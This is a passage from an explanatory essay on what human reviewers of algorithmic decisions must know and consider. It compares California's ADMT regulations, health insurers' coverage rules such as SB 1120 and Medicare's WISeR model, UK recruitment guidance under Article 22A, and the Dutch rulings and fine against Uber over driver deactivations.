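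The agency may not learn of a mistaken self-assessment either. It originally proposed that businesses submit abridged versions of their risk assessments. Under the final rules, they submit the number of assessments, the kinds of personal information involved and a declaration that they did the assessments. The agency can demand a full report within 30 days, but a business that believes it does not use ADMT will not have written one for its use of ADMT. The agency is right that a mistaken self-assessment gives a business no legal protection, but it can't enforce the rules against that business until someone discovers the mistake.

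### One score and two landlords

Suppose two large landlords in California, Alder and Bayview, use the same formula to score applicants for flats. They calculate the score themselves from documents that applicants upload. (Federal law governs scores bought from a credit reporting agency, and the CCPA exempts much of that data.) The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how likely the applicant is to pay the rent on time for a year. The system recommends refusing anyone who scores below 60. Housing decisions count as significant under the regulations unless they depend solely on whether the home is vacant and the payment goes through.

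Ana applies to both landlords for a flat at $2,400 a month and scores 52, mainly because she paid her rent late three times last winter. She had withheld it because her landlord had not repaired the heating, and she paid in full once he did. The documents she uploaded show the late payments but not the reason.

Alder's reviewer sees the score, the data behind it and Ana's documents. He has had training on what the score means, and he can approve any applicant if he finds a mistake or an outdated figure. Alder has a written standard for payment history and bases the decision on whether an applicant meets it. A reason for paying late cannot change whether she does, so Alder considers it irrelevant. Alder has reasonable grounds for this, since judging everyone by the same standard leaves less room for favouritism and its staff do not have to question applicants about private disputes. The reviewer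 confirms that the three payments were late and refuses the application.

For Bayview, the decision is whether Ana is likely to pay *its* rent. Its reviewer has the same screen and a note that the formula cannot distinguish tenants who withheld rent from those who could not afford it. He calls Ana, asks for her letters about the heating and approves her.

Both landlords have trained reviewers with authority to change the result, believe that those reviewers consider everything relevant, and conclude that they are not using ADMT. But only Bayview's reviewer learned the most important fact. Alder can defend itself by citing the agency's assurance that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. An inspector could cite the words "any other information that is relevant" against Alder, but she would first have to reject Alder's view of what it was deciding. The landlords disagree about relevance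 because they have different decision criteria, and the test for human involvement does not specify which criterion to use.

A stricter landlord might refuse everyone who scores below 60, without exception. Only the score could then change a decision, so on Alder's reasoning the reviewer would only have to read the score. That landlord would still fail the test, because its reviewer would have no authority to change the result. Alder's reviewer has some authority because he can correct errors, so Alder does not clearly fail the authority requirement.

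If the inspector won, Alder would have been using ADMT all along without giving applicants the notice or choice the rules require. Under the November 2024 proposal, both landlords would probably have been covered, because both treat the score as a key factor. If they had disputed the word "key", an inspector could have counted how often their decisions followed the score, but she can't use a count to decide whether a dispute about heating is relevant.

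### Appeals to a person

If Alder accepts that it uses ADMT, it would normally have to let applicants opt out, but section 7221(b)(1) allows it to offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The appeal is human intervention, since the reviewer becomes involved after the decision. Alder would still have to give applicants the notice and the right of access, and assess the risks.

As the California Privacy Protection Agency describes the exception, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output that led to the decision and have the authority to change it. He must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to changing the decision. He must also consider what the applicant submits in support of her appeal, and the business must give her a way to submit it. An earlier version called for a "qualified" reviewer. The agency replaced that word with a list of what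 the reviewer must know and do, so that businesses without adequate human review could not use the exception.

The duty to consider the applicant's information means that if Ana sends her letters about the heating, Alder's reviewer has to consider them, even though Alder's staff would never have asked for them. He may still refuse her. The duty covers only what she sends, so whether he should call her former landlord again depends on what "relevant" means.

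Ana also has to know what to send. The law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, lists what the notice must contain, including how the technology works and, where there is no opt-out, how to appeal. Under the final rules, the notice must also state which categories of personal information affect the output. If Ana asked, Alder would have to explain how the system processed her information to produce her result, though it could withhold trade secrets. The explanation could prompt her to mention the heating, as with the loan applicant's parental leave.

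The ADMT rules would give her none of this if Alder's ordinary review passed the test for human involvement. Alder would not have to tell her about the score or invite her to explain the late payments. An automatic refusal followed by an appeal could therefore give a human reviewer more relevant information than a review that takes the business outside the rules. The Working Party's guidelines create a similar difference.

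Many people will have no appeal, though. Separate exceptions let a business refuse an opt-out without offering an appeal when it uses ADMT for hiring, university admissions, allocating work or setting pay. Among other conditions, the technology must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant rejected by such a system may have a right to an explanation, but these rules give them no right to have a person reconsider the decision.

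### Before January 2027

Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements, but they already need to know what "relevant" means. Risk-assessment duties began on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025), and using ADMT for a significant decision is one trigger for them. A landlord has to decide whether its reviewers pass the test to know whether it needs an assessment on that ground. The first submissions are due on 1 April 2028, and they will not include the landlord's reasons for treating a fact like Ana's heating as irrelevant.

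## Health insurance: a list written for one kind of decision

California's privacy agency left "relevant" undefined because its test has to work in many industries. Lawmakers who regulate a single kind of decision can be more specific. A federal regulation lists what private Medicare plans must base their determinations on, and a California statute, SB 1120, does the same for the state's health insurers. These two lists are the best evidence that lawmakers can specify the relevant information in advance.

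### What a coverage reviewer decides

American health insurers check whether the treatments they pay for are medically necessary, which roughly means that the patient's condition calls for the treatment and accepted medical practice supports it. This check is called utilization review, or prior authorization when the doctor has to ask before treating the patient. Insurers may also review treatment while it is under way or after the bill arrives. A patient may go without treatment if the insurer refuses in advance, or have to pay for it herself if the insurer refuses afterwards.

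Suppose Ruth, who is 81, breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a nursing facility to learn to walk again. Her insurer's system compares her age, diagnosis and mobility on arrival with those of past patients and predicts that she will need 16 days. In her second week she gets pneumonia and misses five days of therapy, which the nurses record in their notes. On day 15 her doctor asks for ten more days. The system, which made its prediction before the pneumonia, recommends refusing, and a physician who works for the insurer reviews the case. Coverage depends on whether Ruth still needs the care, so the pneumonia is relevant, and the physician will learn of it if he reads the notes.

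### Allegations against Cigna and UnitedHealth

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Its PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

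Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It rejected the claim that its doctors could refuse requests without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California, alleging that the company had not reviewed claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, as state rules require.

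If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had the training and authority to review these claims, and medical records existed. But opening a file cost money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as a typical claim on the PxDx list, so before PxDx it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay such claims than to deny them.

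One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter suggests that someone had looked at the records this time, but had checked for an earlier deficiency instead of asking whether bone pain was a good enough reason to test for one. Nobody can document a first deficiency before testing for it.

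The allegations against UnitedHealth concern care like Ruth's. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is a proposed class action that began in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), summarised the plaintiffs' allegation that the insurer and the company naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, says the dispute is about post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay.

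In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). These claims rest on a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reported. The case has not reached trial. In May the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

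As Becker's describes it, the promise covers who decides but not what they have to read. If UnitedHealth shows that a physician signed each denial, the plaintiffs will have to argue that a signature doesn't prove the physician made the decision. Evidence of what the physician had read would help either side.

### What the two rules list

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some people with disabilities. Private insurers provide its benefits through Medicare Advantage plans. Under section 422.101(c) of the federal rules, which eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* reproduces as of July 2026, a plan must base its decisions about medical necessity on all of the following:

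- Medicare's coverage criteria, and no others that the regulation does not allow;
- whether the care is "reasonable and necessary" under the Medicare statute;
- the patient's medical history (for example, diagnoses, conditions and functional status), physician recommendations and clinical notes;
- where appropriate, the involvement of the plan's medical director.

In Ruth's case, functional status means how well she can stand and walk, the physician's recommendation is the request for ten more days, and the clinical notes record her pneumonia. The regulation does not mention algorithms, but a plan that relied on the 16-day prediction alone would violate it, because the decision must be based on everything listed.

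The coverage criteria also limit the use of the prediction. A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with its reasons and supporting evidence. If the physician stops payment on day 16 because the system predicted 16 days, the plan is arguably treating the prediction as an unpublished criterion.

SB 1120 deals with algorithms directly. Its sponsor, the California Medical Association, in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024), linked the bill to recent news reports and allegations about health plans. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's medical history and needs, according to his office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only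 a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that. The bill has separate lists for the software and for the person who makes this decision.

| | Medicare Advantage rule | SB 1120, software | SB 1120, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's past | Medical history, with examples | Medical or other clinical history | Medical or other clinical history |
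| The case for treatment | Physician recommendations | Individual clinical circumstances, as the requesting provider presents them | The requesting provider's recommendation; individual clinical circumstances |
| The rest of the record | Clinical notes | "Other relevant clinical information" in the record | No separate item |

The section of the health code that SB 1120 amended also helps missing information reach the reviewer. A plan may ask the doctor only for information "reasonably necessary" to decide. If it cannot decide in time because something it requested has not arrived, it must tell the doctor and the patient in writing what is missing. When it refuses a request, it must give its clinical reasons and the criteria it used, and its notice to the doctor must include the direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If the physician reviewing Ruth's case has overlooked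 her pneumonia, her doctor can call that physician directly.

### Why a list works for this decision

An inspector can enforce much of these lists without first deciding what was relevant. When Alder refused Ana a flat, an inspector would have had to argue with the landlord about whether a heating dispute mattered. At a Californian health plan, an inspector can check whether the reviewer opened the patient's history. If the former Cigna employees described PxDx accurately, a doctor who worked that way at a plan subject to SB 1120 would now be breaking the law, because he would not have reviewed the history. The law would apply even if the patient had already had her test, because it also covers reviews after treatment.

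This is possible partly because the insurer cannot choose its decision criterion as freely as Alder and Bayview could. Two insurers reviewing Ruth's case may disagree about whether she needs ten more days of care, but both have to decide the case on that question rather than on whether she is a profitable customer.

Her medical record also exists before the review begins. Doctors and nurses write down her symptoms, test results and setbacks to treat her, so the insurer can ask for the relevant pages without questioning her about her private life. A bank would have to create a comparable account of why a borrower's income fell.

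The lists can also be short because their readers are trained. A layman would find "individual clinical circumstances" about as useful as "relevant factors", but a physician knows that pneumonia at 81 can set back a patient's recovery from a broken hip and that having had her tonsils out as a child probably doesn't matter. Both rules mostly name places to look, such as the history and the notes, and rely on the physician to recognise what is important there. The same wording would be much less useful in a field without a shared body of knowledge, or without anything like a medical record.

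### What the lists leave open

The software's list in SB 1120 ends with "other relevant clinical information", so even this list depends on the word "relevant", which causes so much trouble elsewhere. The human reviewer's list has no such item, but its "individual clinical circumstances" is nearly as open. It may be wider, because the reviewer's list doesn't limit these circumstances to what the requesting doctor presented.

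The California Department of Insurance's guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the software's list without explaining "relevant". It restates who may decide on medical necessity but omits what that person must review and consider.

The word is still easier to apply here than in the privacy regulation, since the information must be clinical and already in the record. But those limits also exclude facts that may matter. Suppose Ruth lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. If her therapist wrote this down, the physician will see it. If not, neither rule clearly requires anyone to ask, even though her living situation may determine whether she can safely continue her recovery at home.

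The lists also don't explain what to do with the prediction. Suppose the physician has read everything, and the system's figure is 16 days while her doctor's is 26. He has some reason to question the longer stay if the system has usually been right about patients who fell ill during rehabilitation, but very little if nobody has checked. SB 1120 forbids software to base its determination solely on data about groups. It also requires the plan to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, but not to tell the physician what the reviews found. The Medicare regulation has nothing on the subject. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, cover the system but not the person.

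Neither list sets a minimum review time. A physician who scrolled through Ruth's notes in thirty seconds could claim to have considered them, and an inspector would find that claim harder to disprove than if the physician had never opened the notes.

### Human review under Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has seldom required prior authorization. Since January 2026, CMS has been testing it in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for a limited set of services, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every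 refusal.

CMS has gone beyond sector-specific lists by listing the documents needed for individual services. A request should include, as needed, recent visit notes, laboratory or imaging results, earlier treatments, the current treatment plan and the reasons the service is necessary. A separate guide sets documentation requirements for the services covered. A list for one knee operation can be much more exact than a list for medicine in general. CMS could write such lists because it chose services for which Medicare already had public coverage criteria. But each list covers only a small part of medicine, and CMS has to revise it when the coverage policy changes.

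The clinician's task with these documents is less precisely defined. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the review of a refusal as one "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". A clinician who takes that literally starts by assuming that the refusal is right. HFMA reports that Humata, one of the contractors, says its software denies nothing and only flags requests it cannot clear. Every case flagged this way therefore reaches Humata's clinicians with an unfavorable result from the software.

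Critics argue that a clinician's sign-off is not enough to overcome automation bias, especially under a heavy workload, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Telling clinicians how often the software flags requests that they should approve might help, but CMS does not list this among its safeguards.

The contractors also have a financial interest in refusing, because they earn a share of the savings. CMS tries to offset this by auditing their decisions, cutting payments for inaccuracy, and paying nothing for a refusal that is later overturned. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense, and may ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician.

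Evidence from the first months is mixed and mostly concerns administration. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and had questions about some patterns of denial. It told Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reports that CMS has also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions.

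A blank letter also leaves the next reviewer with less information, because the doctor cannot tell which document to add before resubmitting. But as Hanson points out, the letters do not prove that patients lost necessary care. A high refusal rate could mean careless reviews or many poor requests.

Figures on the use of care have the same problem. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

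### Denials reversed on appeal

Appeals look like better evidence, because somebody has decided the same case again. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica reported. (These figures do not measure PxDx, which reviewed claims after treatment.)

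An insurer can object that appeals often come with new documents, so the first reviewer can be right to refuse a request with few records and the second right to approve it with more. This must be true of some cases, because doctors' offices send incomplete requests and patients get worse while they wait. If Ruth's doctor had sent only her admission record, even a careful reviewer would not have found the pneumonia in it.

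It does not fit van Terheyden's case well, though. His test had confirmed the deficiency before he received Cigna's first refusal. If ProPublica's account is correct, the doctor who signed that refusal had not looked at any file, so sending a fuller one would have made no difference.

Even when a document was new, it matters why the first reviewer did not have it. If he asked for the nursing notes and the facility never sent them, he can hardly be blamed. If he could see that the file stopped on the day Ruth arrived and refused coverage without asking for the rest, his review was poor, however well he judged the pages he had. California requires a plan to name any requested information it is still waiting for, which helps distinguish these cases because it can leave a written record of what the plan asked for.

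The 80 per cent figure also covers only people who appealed, who may have had unusually strong cases, so it does not show that 80 per cent of all Cigna's refusals were mistaken. Appeals can be much rarer than in these plans: customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the more than 49 million denials in federal data for 2021, according to PBS News Hour. But people in these plans appealed one refusal in five and won 80 per cent of those appeals, so the insurer or someone above it reversed about one refusal in six, even if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct.

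Under WISeR, the contractor loses its payment for a refusal that is overturned, whether the doctor sent new information or the first clinician missed something already in the file. This gives the contractor a reason to ask for missing notes before refusing, though a weaker one if it expects the doctor to give up. If the doctor does give up, a refusal that a phone call could have prevented stands, and the contractor may be paid for it unless an audit finds the mistake.

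An audit could separate the two explanations. A second clinician would decide a random sample of refusals again using the same files the first reviewer had, so new documents could not explain any disagreement. The auditor would then request any documents that were obviously missing and have the second clinician decide again. Any further changes would show how often the first reviewer should have asked for those documents.

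## Recruiters in Britain and Uber in the Netherlands

An auditor who rechecks an insurer's refusals can compare each one with a medical record. Companies have less complete records of their workers and job applicants, but a recruiter has the candidates' answers and Uber has a log of its drivers' trips. British recruiters could open the candidates' answers but often did not. Uber told a Dutch court that its staff had investigated the drivers whose accounts it closed for fraud, but it could not show what the staff had added to the software's fraud alerts.

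### Candidates scored "red"

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on automated recruitment, describes tools that score candidates for suitability or "fit". The tools analyse written applications and skills tests, using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as being adaptable or resourceful. Hiring managers usually see the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates for the next stage themselves.

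Most employers therefore thought that the tools only supported decisions made by people. The ICO disagreed after looking at what the managers did. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

In the ICO's case study, a manager can see whether each candidate's overall score is red, amber or green, and can read their answers. She concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are solely automated, even though a person made them. Her training had taught her to review all the scores, which she could have done without reading any answers.

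Suppose Tom, who runs a care home's kitchen, applies to be a warehouse supervisor. He has to describe how he handled a sudden change at work. He writes that when his kitchen flooded, he borrowed a school's kitchen and served every meal on time. The tool gives short answers low scores, so it marks him red. The manager knows the job and can put any candidate through. If she reads Tom's answer, she will probably see that the tool scored a good answer low because it was short. She can do this without phoning him, asking for documents or understanding how the tool works.

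Two candidates in the same round can therefore have different legal positions. If the manager weighs up a green candidate's score, profile and answers, that decision has meaningful human involvement. The decision about Tom had none, so he is entitled to the safeguards for solely automated decisions. An employer cannot show that a particular decision had meaningful human involvement by describing its recruitment process as a whole. It also cannot rely on the managers and psychologists who helped to configure the tool, because, as the ICO points out, they did so long before anyone made a decision about a particular candidate.

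A manager who never reads a red candidate's answers cannot find out whether the scores are good. If they are, an employer might argue that she is using her time sensibly. She has 600 applications for one post, 400 of them red, and will interview six people. Even if she read all 400, she might find only one or two candidates who could compete with the best green ones, and she would have less time to tell the best green ones apart.

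She could read 20 of the red applications, chosen at random. This would give her system information about how often the tool marks down people she would have wanted to meet. But the ICO expects meaningful involvement in the decision about every candidate, including the other 380. An employer that cannot manage this may let the tool make the rejections, as long as the employer applies the safeguards. In a survey of 1,000 British human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 per cent said they already automated rejections entirely.

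In a contrasting example, the ICO describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers and considers the tool's recommendation before deciding. The main difference from the case study is that this recruiter reads about every candidate. The recruiter also has other material, such as CVs. If the tool did not use the CVs, they provide outside facts. Tom's, for example, might show that he had already managed a stockroom. The ICO treats this review as meaningful involvement but does not explain whether the answers alone would have been enough.

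### Article 22A and the power to define involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Fit scores are a form of profiling, so an employer that relies heavily on them should expect harder questions about what its managers contribute. Article 22A contains nothing about what those managers need to know.

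The Act also changes the rules for decisions made without human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that under Article 22B the old restrictions on solely automated decisions now apply only where the decision uses special category data, such as health or ethnic origin. For decisions using other data, an organisation can use nearly all the usual legal grounds for processing. The safeguards, now in Article 22C, still apply in both cases and include human intervention.

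An employer that may lawfully let its tool reject Tom has less reason to pretend that a manager made the decision. Shoosmiths makes a similar point about public bodies, which it says largely lose the incentive to involve a person before the decision. Employers still have some incentive to pretend, because they do not have to provide the safeguards in Article 22C if they can claim meaningful human involvement.

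Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to write a rule for recruitment as specific as California's rule for health insurers, for example that a manager who has not opened a candidate's answers is not meaningfully involved in rejecting that candidate. A minister could also decide that a quick look at a score is enough. Shoosmiths observes that the government could use such powers to "greenlight" types of processing.

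A separate House of Lords bill, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, would have gone a little further for public bodies by requiring them to generate logs automatically and ensure that final decision-makers could challenge a system's output. It would not have helped Tom, because he applied to a private company. The bill passed the Lords in February 2025 but had not reached the Commons by January 2026, and Shoosmiths thought it unlikely to progress without government support.

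The details therefore depend mostly on the ICO's guidance. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO consulted on its draft until 29 May 2026, so the final wording may differ. The ICO has also promised separate guidance on recruitment and selection.

In the draft, the ICO wants the explanation of a solely automated decision to cover that particular decision and the factors that contributed to it. A general notice about how the system works would not be enough. With a specific explanation, Tom could send a longer answer about the flooded kitchen. The ICO also asks organisations to record how the person reviewed the decision and to monitor the results. If reviewers regularly change decisions, they may have found a fault in the system.

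An organisation must respond to Tom's request without undue delay and normally within a month, which it can extend by two more months if the case is complex. By then someone else may have the job. The ICO suggests considering how far people can reverse the effects of a decision in the time available, but a review before the rejection would avoid the problem.

### The Amsterdam ruling on deactivated drivers

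On paper, Uber's review was more thorough than that of most of the recruiters. Uber uses software that applies dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. One rule compared the number of rides a driver had completed with the number of cancelled rides for which he had received a fee. He had collected many such fees in a short time, so the rule flagged him for possible cancellation-fee fraud.

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They argued that the decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber said in its defence in 2021 that a specialised team investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on this explanation, the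 district court found that the human involvement was meaningful.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. As BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the case, Uber's protocols required staff to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. This is close to what European regulators ask for. But Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced these three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or otherwise let them give their side. Uber had sent them messages that did not specify what they had done wrong, and had told them the decision was final.

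The court had other reasons for doubt. The team worked remotely from Kraków, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with them after a warning and a temporary block. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

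The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Uber had told him what behaviour it objected to, and nobody disputed that he had been interviewed before it closed his account. The court considered this enough to make actual human intervention (what the ICO calls "involvement") plausible. Shoosmiths reports that an Austrian court has since found that discussing outcomes with the people affected counted against treating decisions as solely automated, as did training, record-keeping and routine scrutiny of the results.

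An interview is good evidence that the reviewer had a chance to learn outside facts, but it does not prove that he used them, since he may have made up his mind before the call. The missing interviews also do not prove that the other reviews were worthless, because Uber's staff might have studied weeks of trip records and correctly concluded that all three drivers had cheated. TaxiPoint reports that Uber maintained after the ruling that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. But Uber needed to show the court what its reviewers had done in each driver's case, which only Uber could do, and it described a procedure instead.

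A short note in each file might have been enough if it had recorded which trips the employee examined, what innocent explanations he considered and why he rejected them. The court's reasoning, as BDK Advokati presents it, does not make an interview compulsory in every case, but Uber offered nothing in place of one for these three drivers.

### What the drivers could find out

The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the judgments, companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight these carried at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and could help drivers get round its fraud checks. The court accepted that a company might withhold some details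 but found a complete refusal disproportionate.

Uber's argument about evasion has some merit, because a driver who knows exactly how many cancellations trigger a flag can stop just below that number. But that risk gives Uber no reason to keep anything from its own reviewers. Uber could also have told a driver which trips it found suspicious without revealing the threshold.

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, since an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The court rejected the fourth driver's request for information about the algorithm, for example, because he had been interviewed and it therefore treated the decision as having real human involvement.

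Six months later, the district court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had given further information only about the human review and had again argued that the decisions were not automated. The court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. So Uber was still explaining what its staff did in general, but the drivers needed to know why the software had selected them.

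### The €825 million fine

A much larger case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority, the AP, took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. The AP found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers when its systems suspected fraud, and had automatically suspended or permanently removed drivers when customers gave them low ratings. According to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP treated these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

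The suspected frauds included taking detours to increase fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The events took place from 2018 to 2022. The AP also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land (2026), the AP said Uber had since stopped the practice.

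Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is not a count of everyone affected, and the AP has not published a total, according to PPC Land. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirms that Uber has appealed, and a court may still reject the AP's account of the facts or reduce the fine.

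Despite its size, the fine provides less guidance on what reviewers need to know than the 2023 ruling does. The appeal court had to decide whether two employees' work counted as a real review. The AP found that nobody had looked at these cases, so it did not have to consider how good a review would have been. A National Law Review comment on the decision advises businesses to check that a reviewer has "sufficient information, authority and ability" to depart from the system's recommendation. It does not explain what would be sufficient when the case involves a driver whose passengers dislike him or one the software suspects of fraud.

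### Two drivers, two lists

Suppose Uber's software flags Daniel because he collected 14 cancellation fees on a Saturday night, and Samira's average rating has fallen below the minimum for her city. A reviewer must decide whether each of them may keep driving. Applying the five kinds of information to their cases gives two rather different lists.

| | Daniel: suspected fraud | Samira: low ratings |
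|---|---|---|
| Decision criterion | Whether he deliberately obtained fees to which he was not entitled | Whether her service is below the standard that Uber requires |
| Output and its meaning | Which rule flagged him, and how far he exceeded its threshold | Her average, the number of ratings behind it and the period they cover |
| Input data | Times and locations of the 14 trips, and how long he waited | Individual ratings, and whether a few very low ones account for the fall |
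| Outside facts | His explanation, messages from passengers, road closures | Passengers' comments, and causes beyond her control, such as high fares |
| Record of errors | How often such flags turn out to be false | Whether passengers rate some groups of drivers lower for the same service |

Daniel's case depends on a few events and on what he intended. The trip log shows that he drove to each pick-up point and waited, which makes fraud less likely. He tells the reviewer that police had closed the road outside a stadium and his passengers could not reach him. The reviewer can check this in a few minutes. If it is true, there is no longer a reason to suspect him of fraud, however unusual 14 cancellations may be.

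An explanation from Samira would probably be less useful. She may not know which passengers rated her badly, or why, so the reviewer needs the ratings and comments more than her recollection of several hundred trips. He should also compare her with drivers who work the same hours in the same area. If they all received lower ratings after fares went up, passengers may be blaming her for the price.

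Intentions matter much more in Daniel's case than in Samira's, because he did not commit fraud if he meant no harm, while she may mean well and still brake too hard. The number of ratings could change the decision about Samira, since an average of 12 ratings is far less reliable than an average of 500, but it has no bearing on why Daniel cancelled his trips.

The two cases also differ in urgency. If Daniel is cheating, he can cheat again tonight, so Uber has an argument for suspending him first and investigating immediately afterwards. Samira's average has fallen over several weeks. Unless the comments suggest that she is dangerous, Uber can review her case while she keeps working. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, made no such distinction in the statement that PPC Land quotes. She said that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

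Mills & Reeve note that a company in Britain may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to make automated decisions, provided the safeguards are in place. Uber could then suspend either driver automatically and have a person review the suspension later. This system depends on drivers knowing they can ask for that review. PPC Land mentions Dutch research in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

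### Unread answers and missing accounts

Tom's manager and Daniel's reviewer would need different kinds of help. Tom's manager could open the file that held everything that could have saved his application. More information would probably have made things worse, because she was already skipping most of what she had. She needed fewer applications, more time or a firm instruction to read the answers before seeing the colours. If Daniel's reviewer has only the software's findings, he can't learn from them that police had closed the road, so someone has to ask Daniel.

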